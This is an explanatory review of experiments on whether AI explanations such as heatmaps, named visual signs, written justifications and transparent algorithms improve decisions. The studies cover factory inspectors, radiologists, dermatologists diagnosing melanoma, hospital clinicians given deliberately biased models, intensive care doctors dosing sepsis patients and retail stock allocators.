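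This may help explain why Siemens workers caught more of the AI's errors with heatmaps while radiologists caught fewer. A worker can compare a red patch with a faultless board, but a radiologist looking at a faint shadow has no picture of what this patient's healthy lung should look like. The quality of the heatmaps may also matter. Neither experiment tested these possible reasons directly.

In the second experiment, a correct box reduced errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one raised them by 24.8. If people behaved the same way whatever the share of misplaced boxes, boxes would stop helping on moulds correctly judged faulty once that share passed about 55%. In the experiment, it was only about 18%. The 55% figure is only a rough guide, because people would probably learn to ignore boxes that were wrong half the time.

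The chocolate study also shows that an AI verdict alone doesn't always help. In the first experiment, people made errors at about the same rate with the verdict alone as with no AI, and only the boxes lowered the error rate. By contrast, laypeople judging circuit boards gained 9 points from the score, so it's even harder to guess what the score alone did for the Siemens workers.

The participants were not quality inspectors, the AI was simulated and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, so the exact figures may not apply to a real factory. But people in both experiments, like the Siemens workers, knew exactly what a faultless product looked like. If the anomaly heatmaps had often pointed to the wrong part of the board, the workers might have rejected correct advice more often instead of less often.

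### Would heatmaps help as much in everyday work?

In both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, more than experts would usually see. The researchers expect this had little effect on their findings because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison within each experiment fair, but heatmaps could still help more or less when defects or lesions are rare.

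The difference could be especially large in radiology. According to the preprint's supplement, about one chest X-ray in 500 shows a lung nodule, a common type of lesion. Among 10,000 ordinary X-rays, about 20 would show nodules. If the AI made errors at the same rates as in the experiment, it would correctly flag about 14 of these and wrongly flag about 700 others. About one flag in 50 would be correct, compared with five in eight in the experiment. Radiologists might then use heatmaps to dismiss false alarms quickly, or they might stop paying attention to the heatmaps.

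Senoner and colleagues also note that they tested only visual inspection and only heatmaps. Even within that area, their results are better than many others. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, the review of 68 heatmap studies, found that null effects and even harm were quite common. The Siemens task may have been unusually favourable to explanations, because the anomaly heatmaps and reference photographs let workers check almost at once whether a highlighted part was wrong.

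The radiologists had no such reference but still gained 4.7 points, more than the 1.5 points Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found among hospital doctors. Senoner and colleagues suggest the hospital doctors may have gained less because they also saw deliberately biased AI, which could have lowered their trust in the explanations.

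## Dermatologists given the visual signs behind a melanoma prediction

A heatmap shows where an AI found something suspicious but not what it found. Researchers at the German Cancer Research Center and partner hospitals built a system that also names the finding in terms dermatologists use. They ran two studies in which dermatologists used it to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Compared with the AI's predictions alone, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the study reported in 2024, but produced a significant gain of 2.8 percentage points in the one reported in 2025. However, in both studies the dermatologists always saw the explanations last, on images they had already judged.

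### How the system names what it sees

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness of heatmaps, which show the area of an image that influenced the AI but not what the AI reacted to there. Suppose a heatmap highlights the lower left of a lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious structure there will assume that the AI reacted to it, but the AI may have reacted to a surgical ink mark in the same area. If the dermatologist finds nothing suspicious there, they can't tell from the heatmap what influenced the AI.

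To train their system, the researchers gave 14 dermatologists 3,611 magnified photographs of lesions and the correct diagnoses. The dermatologists picked from a fixed list the signs that justified each diagnosis and marked where they saw them. Signs of melanoma on the list include grey patterns, white lines and black dots near the edge of the lesion.

Describing a visual sign in words can add a lot to showing its location. For example, lines radiating from a lesion's edge suggest melanoma if they cover only part of the edge, but a harmless mole if they go all the way round. A heatmap could highlight the edge in both cases, but a dermatologist who is also given the written sign knows to check how far round the lines go.

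The AI learned to detect each sign, and it predicts melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma signs. The researchers also trained it to look in the right places. They compared the area that most influenced the AI with the area the dermatologists had marked, using a standard measure of overlap:

overlap = 2 × shared area ÷ (AI's area + dermatologists' area)

Training penalised the AI for naming the wrong signs and for low overlap between its areas and those marked by clinicians. If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 0.5. On new images, the overlap averaged 0.48, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary model.

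The signs the AI named overlapped less with the clinicians' choices, at 0.27 on the same scale. But pairs of clinicians looking at the same lesion reached only 0.28, which shows that dermatologists often disagree about which signs a lesion has, even when they choose from the same list. Chanda and colleagues describe the AI as strongly aligned with clinicians, which is fair in the sense that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

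A sentence on screen names the sign, and a white outline marks the area. The outline comes from Grad-CAM, which also produced the radiologists' heatmaps in Senoner and colleagues' experiment. The researchers used an outline because the dermatologists they consulted said that a coloured overlay hid the lesion and forced them to keep switching back to the original image.

### The 2024 study: more trust but little extra accuracy

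The participants were 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each judged 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, in three phases at least two weeks apart. They had no AI in the first phase, the AI's prediction in the second, and the same prediction with an explanation in the third.

| | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
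| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's prediction raised clinicians' balanced accuracy by about 6 points. The explanation added only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 did not change. On average, the clinicians remained well below the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test images.

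Clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations (p = 0.009), but showed no sign of getting better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI was correct on 81% of the images, the published rates imply that clinicians followed correct predictions about 2 percentage points more often with explanations and wrong ones about 5 points more often. The increase for wrong predictions was not significant (p = 0.126), so it is only weak evidence that explanations increased overreliance.

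Accuracy may not fully reflect what would have happened to patients. Clinicians could choose "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)"; a nevus is a mole. A clinician who chose "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma got the diagnosis wrong, but the cancer would still have been removed.

The paper's headline result is that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the AI by 17.52% (both p < 0.0001). On the 10-point scales that clinicians used, however, average confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each.

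The published percentages are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which exaggerate increases. If one rating rises from 5 to 10 and another falls from 10 to 5, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the average rating hasn't changed. The increases in trust and confidence were still clearer than any gain in accuracy, as they were for the fraud analysts.

Clinicians seem to have read the explanations. When they and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, they trusted the AI somewhat more if it named signs they had chosen in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative. Chanda and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI often gave "melanoma simulator" as its reason. One of the dermatologists who prepared the training data had used this label for most moles, and many participants disagreed with it.

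The explanations also showed whether the AI had found strong or weak evidence for a sign, information that clinicians could not see in the second phase. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the named signs, the outlines and this information about certainty.

### The 2025 study: a small gain

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the last two phases with 76 dermatologists and a new version of the AI, and tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, eight of melanomas and eight of moles, with the AI's predictions. About three weeks later, they judged the same images with both the predictions and explanations.

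| Balanced accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| 51 tracked by webcam | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| 25 tracked by a dedicated device | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

Each of the 16 images is worth 6.25 points, so the overall gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The 95% confidence interval, worked back from the p-value, is roughly 0.6 to 5 points, so the true gain could be very small.

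The 25 dermatologists who used the dedicated device gained almost as much as the webcam group, but their gain was not statistically significant. Because the group was so small, the confidence interval is wide, from about −2 to 7 points, and the result neither confirms nor contradicts the webcam group's gain.

The 2024 version of the AI based its diagnosis on the signs it detected. The 2025 version has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, so the researchers could also train it on images without annotations. This improved its accuracy, but the sign it shows may no longer be the reason for its diagnosis. The sign could still help a dermatologist, who can check whether it is there even if the AI didn't rely on it.

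### Could judging the images twice explain the gain?

As with the fraud analysts, any improvement could have come from practice rather than the explanations. The dermatologists also judged the same images twice, so they might have remembered them.

If half of the dermatologists had started with each version, any advantage of going second would have cancelled out. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 experiments on reading medical images. Memory could have affected 68 of them, of which 22 balanced the order in this way and 14 used the same order for everyone, as both melanoma studies did.

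Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though they acknowledge that the evidence comes from radiology. In one study they cite, *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?* (Evans, Marom and colleagues, 2016), radiologists who had just memorised a set of X-rays correctly told old images from new ones 65% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After an average of 50 days, they did no better than guessing.

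The melanoma study's phases were only three weeks apart on average, and sometimes only two. But earlier research cited by Evans and colleagues supports the reply, because it found that memory for medical images was barely better than chance after one to three days.

But the dermatologists had a better chance of remembering their images. They studied 16 images for as long as they liked and had to diagnose each one, whereas the radiologists saw 72 X-rays for three seconds each. Abnormal images may also be easier to remember. In *Relationships between expertise and distinctiveness* (Schill, Wolfe and Brady, 2021), radiologists remembered breast images with a visible abnormality better than normal ones, although the researchers tested this only within a single session.

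A dermatologist who recalled hesitating over an image might look more carefully the second time, even though remembering it would not reveal the correct diagnosis. Clinicians in the 2024 study also saw the explanations last and on familiar images, yet they gained only 0.9 points, so judging images again doesn't seem to produce a large gain on its own. However, they had already seen each image twice by then, and a third look may help less than a second.

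A group that saw only the predictions both times would have shown how much dermatologists improve without explanations.

The gain would also be hard to interpret if the predictions had changed between phases. The 2024 paper states that they were identical. The 2025 paper only implies it, and also describes an ordinary model that the researchers trained for comparison. On the main test set, that model had a balanced accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 86.5% for the explainable one. If the first phase had used the ordinary model, better predictions could account for part of the gain.

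### What the eye movements show

The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second. More fixations can be a sign of greater mental effort.

| Average fixations per image | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed with the AI | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made more eye fixations when they disagreed with the AI. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as deeper engagement with these cases. The disagreement may have made dermatologists look more closely, but difficult lesions could have caused both the disagreement and the extra fixations.

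The explanations added two or three fixations per image. At an average of 0.3 seconds each, that is less than one extra second of looking. The screen now included a sentence and an outline, so dermatologists may have been reading the sentence rather than thinking harder about the lesion. The totals can't show which. Chanda and colleagues note that eye tracking cannot show why someone looked at something.

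The absolute fixation counts also depend heavily on the equipment. When dermatologists agreed with a prediction shown alone, the webcams recorded 8.2 fixations per image and the dedicated device recorded 19.4.

In a press release carried by Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health industry site, senior author Titus Brinker said that explainable AI "can also support endurance in difficult cases" and help prevent fatigue. The study didn't measure fatigue, and fixations went up with explanations. Difficult lesions, those that dermatologists disagreed about, attracted slightly more fixations with the prediction alone (a correlation of 0.14) and still did with explanations (0.13 within both the webcam group and the dedicated-device group). The correlation with explanations drops to 0.01 when the two groups are combined, but their devices recorded very different numbers of fixations.

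### Why did only the 2025 study find a significant gain?

Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons. The 2025 participants only had to diagnose each lesion, while those in 2024 also rated their confidence and trust. The 2025 AI had a higher balanced accuracy (86.5% compared with 81%). It also showed only the sign it was most confident about, whereas the 2024 version could show several, which may have confused people.

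The better AI probably accounts for little by itself, because it should have raised accuracy both with and without explanations. It could increase the effect of explanations, because extra agreement with the AI would more often be correct. But if the 2024 clinicians had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 86.5% of the time, explanations would have raised their accuracy by only about 0.4 points more than they did.

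Showing fewer signs is a more plausible reason, since the sign the AI is most confident about is also more likely to be correct. But the contrast may be smaller than the 2025 paper suggests. That paper says the 2024 system showed all the predicted signs, including low-confidence ones. According to the 2024 paper's methods, participants saw a separate explanation for each sign the AI was confident about, and saw a low-confidence sign only if it was confident about none.

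The difference between the 2024 and 2025 gains may also be due to chance. The 2024 gain of 0.9 points has a confidence interval of roughly −1 to 3, which overlaps with much of the 2025 interval. If the true gains were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Among participants whose accuracy changed, similar shares improved in both years (60% in 2024 and 63% in 2025).

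Another possible reason is practice with the explanations. Both studies offered to credit participants in the paper, and more than 30 of the clinicians credited in 2025 were also credited in 2024. Many of the 2025 participants had therefore probably used an earlier version of the system and may have learned how to use its explanations.

### Do more experienced dermatologists benefit more?

If explanations work by drawing on what experts know, dermatologists who know the signs well should gain more from seeing them named. The 2024 study found weak support for this. Clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2, p = 0.03). In the study's published *Peer Review File*, the researchers attribute this difference to familiarity with the descriptive terms the AI uses. Some dermatologists prefer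 more metaphorical terms, so the AI's wording could put them off.

The 2025 study found no such relationship (−0.08, p = 0.55). Chanda and colleagues point out that it measured experience in years as a dermatologist, while clinicians in the 2024 study reported how often they used dermoscopy and whether they took part in research on it. A dermatologist can practise for 20 years and rarely use dermoscopy, so the 2024 measure is probably closer to knowledge of the signs. But both correlations are imprecise, and chance could explain the difference.

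### Are named signs better than a heatmap?

Neither study compared named signs with a heatmap or tested the words and outlines separately, so we can't tell whether using dermatologists' own vocabulary contributed to the gains.

In a similar experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and finally with a prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). The heatmap added 0.8 points, which was not significant and is almost the same as the 0.9 points that named signs added in the 2024 melanoma study.

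Ud Din and colleagues think explanations based on concepts clinicians recognise are more promising than heatmaps. But only six of the 51 studies they reviewed tested such explanations, and they rated about 60% of the 51 as having a high risk of bias. The best test would be to randomly assign dermatologists to see the same predictions alone, with a heatmap, or with named visual signs.

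## Hospital doctors given wrong AI advice

One argument for explanations is that they should help people notice an AI's mistakes. With heatmaps, Siemens workers overruled more of the AI's errors and radiologists overruled fewer, but each group saw only five errors. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested this more directly by giving hospital clinicians AI models designed to make mistakes.

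Explanations have helped researchers find faults in AI models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an AI that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Examining how it worked revealed that it treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. Such a model could make wrong predictions once visiting habits changed. But researchers can study a model for weeks, while a doctor has to notice the problem from the AI's explanation for one patient while making a diagnosis.

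### Three models with built-in biases

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The patients all had acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could no longer keep the gases in their blood at safe levels. Clinicians read each patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, and looked at a chest X-ray. They then judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were causes.

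Each clinician judged two patients without AI, three with a sound model and three with a biased one. The AI scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. When a score was above 50, the group with explanations also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, the kind that Senoner and colleagues gave to radiologists.

The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah, describes three biases, of which each clinician met only one:

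- The pneumonia model gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or over.
- The heart failure model gave a high score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The COPD model gave a high score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

The researchers didn't tell clinicians which predictions came from a biased model. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

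Someone who knew how to read the heatmaps could see the bias in them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the pneumonia model's heatmap for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a clue to age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a score based on bones is weak evidence of it. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. The heart failure model's heatmap highlighted body fat, study co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

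### How much accuracy the heatmaps recovered

Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% of their answers right.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) | +1.5 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) | +2.3 points |

The figures in brackets are changes from the accuracy without AI, and the published 2.3 differs slightly from the other figures because of rounding.

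Biased AI predictions lowered doctors' accuracy far more than sound ones raised it. Heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and Healthcare Dive reports that this gain was not statistically significant.

The averages understate the harm, because each biased model was biased for only one of the three diagnoses and predicted the other two normally. If clinicians still gained 2.9 points on those two, their accuracy on the third must have fallen by about 40 points. By the same reasoning, the heatmaps recovered only about 4 of those 40 points. The true figures could be less extreme, since a clinician who wrongly accepts pneumonia may also reject the real cause and get two answers wrong.

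The study was too small to detect explanation effects of the size it found. With nine answers per clinician for each kind of model, the true effect would have had to be about 4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The 95% confidence interval for the explanation effect runs from roughly −1 to 4 points for sound models and −1 to 5 points for biased ones. These figures assume that all the answers were independent. Answers from one clinician or about one patient tend to be right or wrong together, so the real intervals are probably wider and the effect needed is probably larger.

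So the heatmaps may have recovered none of the loss caused by the biased models, or around half of it, but are very unlikely to have recovered all of it. This weakens the case for relying on explanations as a safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration has called for AI models' logic to be as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning, according to the University of Michigan.

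Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". This may be difficult, because the clinician has to know that the heatmap shows what influenced the AI, not where the disease is, and then conclude that the score is worthless. Someone who uses the heatmap to locate disease will look at a highlighted collarbone, find nothing of interest, and still see a high pneumonia score on the screen. Even a clinician who rejects the score is left with their own unaided judgement, which was wrong about a quarter of the time.

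### Did the biased models spoil the test?

Senoner and colleagues think the sound model's heatmaps may have helped less than their own because the biased models lowered clinicians' trust. But clinicians without heatmaps saw the biased predictions too, so a general loss of trust would have affected both groups. The objection is strongest if the heatmaps themselves lowered trust, for example because a highlighted collarbone made the AI look foolish. In that case, we might expect clinicians with heatmaps to have rejected many more of the biased predictions than clinicians without them, and there is little sign that they did. A group that saw only sound models would have tested the objection properly.

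There may also be no real difference between the two groups, since the confidence interval for the radiologists' gain overlaps heavily with the rough one for the hospital clinicians. The studies also used different measures and tasks. A radiologist looking for a lung lesion has only the X-ray, while the hospital clinicians had full clinical information, so a heatmap on the X-ray could affect only part of their reasoning.

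The test would also have been less useful without the biased models, because real models can fail for particular groups of patients. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, describes tests of models that detect fluid around the lungs. Performance, measured as the share of sick patients flagged minus the share of healthy patients flagged, was 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients than the average across groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that one model's rate of missed diagnoses varied more between groups than radiologists' did, even though the model was about as accurate overall.

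Some models may make the same kind of error as the models in the experiment. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes research into whether chest X-ray models use patients' demographics as a shortcut to a diagnosis, much as the biased pneumonia model used age.

These examples are research models, not products used in hospitals, and their failures are milder than a rule that everyone over 80 has pneumonia. The experiment therefore probably overstates the harm a typical biased model would do. But it also made the bias unusually easy to spot. A model that diagnoses Black patients less accurately may still highlight the lungs, so a clinician would see nothing unusual.

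### When the explanation and the advice are not both right

A biased model's heatmap that highlights the collarbones is a poor explanation for wrong advice. Explanations can also be poor when the advice is right, or convincing when it is wrong. Kayser and colleagues studied all of these combinations in their chest X-ray experiment. They presented the AI's advice alone, with a heatmap, with text or with both.

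Three radiologists decided whether each piece of advice was correct, then rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. When the advice was wrong, they rated how well the explanation highlighted features relevant to the suggested finding. For example, if the AI wrongly suggested pneumonia, a heatmap highlighting a real shadow in the lung would score higher than one highlighting the shoulder.

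| | Explanation rated in the top half | Explanation rated in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Supports the right answer | Casts doubt on the right answer |
| Advice wrong | Supports the wrong answer | Casts doubt on the wrong answer |

When the explanation and the AI's advice were both good or both bad, people who saw a heatmap and text together were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.005), although the paper elsewhere gives the gain as 4.3 points. When one was good and the other bad, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with heatmaps alone (p < 0.05) and 3.9 points lower with heatmaps and text together (p = 0.06).

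Kayser and colleagues ran many comparisons, which makes some false positives likely. After they corrected for this, the gain from matching heatmaps and text was still significant, but some other effects no longer were. The evidence that matching explanations help is therefore stronger than the evidence that mismatched ones do harm.

The similar average accuracy of the four versions depends on which images the researchers chose. They picked cases to spread the explanation ratings as evenly as possible. In the larger set they chose from, explanations for wrong advice tended to be rated much lower than explanations for right advice, so a hospital using this AI might see fewer mismatches between the quality of an explanation and the correctness of the advice.

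As a rough estimate from the published figures, heatmaps with text would raise accuracy if they matched the advice in more than about 38% of cases, or 48% using the smaller estimate of the gain. Heatmaps alone would have to match in about 73% of cases, because they raised accuracy by only about 1.8 points when they matched.

### Why written explanations misled people

When the AI was wrong, text explanations alone were the riskiest format. People were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the text was highly rated, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than people who saw no explanation (all p < 0.05).

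One reason may be that the AI first chose a finding, then wrote a justification for it in the style of the radiology reports it was trained on. A wrong diagnosis could therefore come with a fluent, professional sentence supporting it. A heatmap has no authoritative wording, and it can highlight a part of the image that obviously makes no sense.

On average, participants nevertheless ranked text explanations first of the four versions and heatmaps last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same model and were right equally often.

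The heatmaps seemed to help some people catch errors. Among participants who correctly rejected wrong advice, those who had seen worse heatmaps rated them more useful. This fits the idea that a nonsensical heatmap can reveal a mistake, though Jabbour and colleagues could not confirm it.

The experiments' results may have differed because Kayser and colleagues encouraged people to check the AI. After every explained case, they asked participants how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right or wrong. They also doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth. The Michigan clinicians had to diagnose the patient, and most did not know that the AI might be biased. If prompting made the difference, a hospital that displays heatmaps would also have to train its staff to question them.

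Clinicians can also reject wrong advice without much help from explanations. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, a summary of research by Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025), describes UK clinicians deciding whether to switch patients from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. They often disregarded the AI's incorrect recommendations but seldom used the available explanations.

### Intensive care doses with no known right answer

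These experiments all marked clinicians against a correct answer. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied how 86 intensive care doctors chose doses for patients with sepsis, a decision with no known correct answer. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, and decades of research have not established the best dose for each patient.

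Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients from a set of 24. For some patients they had only the clinical information. For others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the doses suggested by an AI, or the AI's doses with a feature attribution. The AI was trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients.

The researchers compared the doses with those that doctors chose for the same patients without extra information:

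| What doctors also saw | Average change in fluid | Average change in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/hour | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
| AI's doses | 90 ml/hour | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 ml/hour | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

The AI significantly changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the doses alone may have persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or that the explanations may have been too basic. Some doctors said the factors listed didn't make physiological sense.

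Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so their opinions were a poor indicator of what the explanations did.

None of this shows whether the AI or its explanations made the prescriptions better. Suppose doctors would give a patient 200 ml of fluid an hour on their own, but give 290 after seeing the AI recommend 300. The AI has moved their dose by 90 ml an hour. If the best dose is 300, their error has shrunk from 100 ml to 10. If the best dose is 200, they would have been right on their own and are now 90 ml too high. If it is 245, they have gone from 45 ml too low to 45 ml too high.

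A common measure of influence has the same limitation:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (AI's dose − initial dose)

The score is 0 for a doctor who ignores the AI and 1 for one who adopts its dose. In the example, the doctors score 90 ÷ 100 = 0.9 whichever dose is best, because the formula does not include the best dose.

For the same reason, the finding that explanations added no influence doesn't show that they were useless. They could have drawn doctors towards the AI's good suggestions and away from its bad ones, which would have improved the prescriptions but left the average change about the same. They could equally have done the reverse. To find out, researchers would have to know which suggestions were good.

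It is hard to judge doctors' prescriptions by whether they agree with each other. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors given identical information about a patient chose widely varying doses. They changed their prescription after seeing the AI's advice in 105 of 228 trials, but this measures how often the advice influenced them, not whether their prescriptions improved.

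Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing clearly dangerous advice, since they can recognise some bad doses without knowing the best one. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested such advice on 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated hospital room (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 2024). The doctors examined a mannequin, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, and then saw the AI's doses on a screen alongside four kinds of explanation. They could then change their prescription.

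Eye-tracking glasses recorded an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). Doctors looked at the explanations only slightly more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 94 fixations compared with 75. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the doses, but there was no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what. The study was too small to rule out that they did.

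The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the AI's by 0.30 µg/kg/min when its advice was unsafe, compared with 0.04 when it was safe. This may only be because the unsafe suggestions were further from what the doctors would have prescribed anyway. Every doctor saw the explanations every time, so the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted the unsafe doses just as well without the explanations.

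## Retail staff choosing between a transparent and an opaque stock algorithm

Most of the experiments so far used past or simulated cases, so mistakes didn't harm patients or lose companies money. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues studied retail employees making real decisions about how much stock to send to each store (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, 2022). The employees accepted more advice from a machine learning model they couldn't understand than from a simple rule they could, and sales were higher with the opaque model. But the two tools differed in more than transparency, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

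### A three-week average and a machine learning model

The experiment took place at Tapestry, a New York company that at the time owned the fashion brands Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out (a "stockout") and loses sales. If they send too many, goods sit unsold in one store while another may need them.

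Brown describes the two algorithms in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT Sloan. Each algorithm supplied the recommendations for half of the decisions.

The transparent algorithm was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales:

forecast = w₁ × last week's sales + w₂ × sales two weeks ago + w₃ × sales three weeks ago

The weights add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a store sold 8 handbags last week, 3 the week before and 2 the week before that. The forecast is 4 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 5.3, so the rule would suggest sending about five. An allocator can redo this sum and see that most of the forecast comes from last week's high sales.

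The opaque algorithm was a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of data and other information, such as promotions and holidays. It relied on patterns in the data instead of a written rule. It might also suggest five handbags, but an allocator couldn't trace how it had reached that number.

Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement, so with either one they had to decide whether to change their minds.

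### Higher sales with the opaque model

Allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often. When they used the transparent rule, stockouts were more frequent, fewer items were sold, and revenue was lower. Brown gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so we can't compare them with the gains and losses in other experiments.

DeStefano and colleagues report this result under "high perceived uncertainty", when staff felt unsure what would sell. It may not hold for products with steady year-round sales, such as a plain black wallet. The study is also still a working paper. MIT's *Research & Publications* page for Kellogg, which lists work from as late as 2026, gives only the October 2022 version.

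The experiment's main advantage is that it studied real decisions. Allocators worked with products and stores they knew, and their decisions made or lost the company money. The outcome was also more informative than in the study of sepsis doses, where nobody knew which prescription was best. A retailer choosing between these two tools would learn more from this experiment than from a laboratory test in which students allocate hypothetical products.

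### Why staff overruled a rule they could follow

To find out why the transparent rule did worse, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. They proposed two mechanisms based on these interviews.

They call the first "overconfident troubleshooting". When the transparent rule made a surprising recommendation, allocators tried to work out why and often made up a story that connected the sales figures to the result. That story gave them a reason to overrule the recommendation. DeStefano and colleagues argue that allocators did this because they overestimated how well they understood complex processes.

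Suppose an allocator planned to send three handbags to the store in the example, but the rule suggests five. The allocator sees that last week's 8 sales raised the forecast, assumes a busload of tourists caused them, and sends three. If demand has really risen and six customers want the bag, the store runs out and loses three sales. If the opaque model had suggested five, the allocator would have had no single figure to explain away.

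A three-week average is easy to understand, so the allocators probably overrated their knowledge of why sales had gone up or down, rather than their grasp of the arithmetic. They could see from the rule which week had raised the forecast, but not whether the increase would last.

This may be why transparency seemed to do harm at Tapestry but heatmaps helped at Siemens. An inspector can look where the heatmap points and see whether a component is missing. An allocator can follow the algorithm's calculation but can't check the answer, because it depends on next week's customers. The closest parallel among the visual tasks is the simulated chocolate factory, where people rejected correct advice because a misplaced box made them think the AI was wrong.

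But staff who overruled the rule were not necessarily overconfident, because its three-week average ignored promotions and holidays. If last week's sales were high because the handbag was on offer, an allocator who knows this has a good reason to send fewer than five. The machine learning model took promotions into account, so the allocator would have less reason to correct it. Staff may also have thought that a three-week average was too crude. If so, they trusted the rule less because they could see a real weakness in it, and a more sophisticated transparent model might not have lost their trust in the same way.

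The interviews can't show which account is right. Researchers could test for overconfidence by asking allocators how sure they were each time they overruled a recommendation, then checking whether the changes they were surest about improved sales. They could also check whether overruling worked better when allocators cited a promotion or another fact the rule ignored.

### Trust in a tool that colleagues helped to build

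The second mechanism is "social proofing", which means relying on what respected peers think when you are unsure. Allocators couldn't examine the opaque model's reasoning, but they knew that colleagues with the same kind of experience had helped develop and test it, and they could take that as a sign that it worked.

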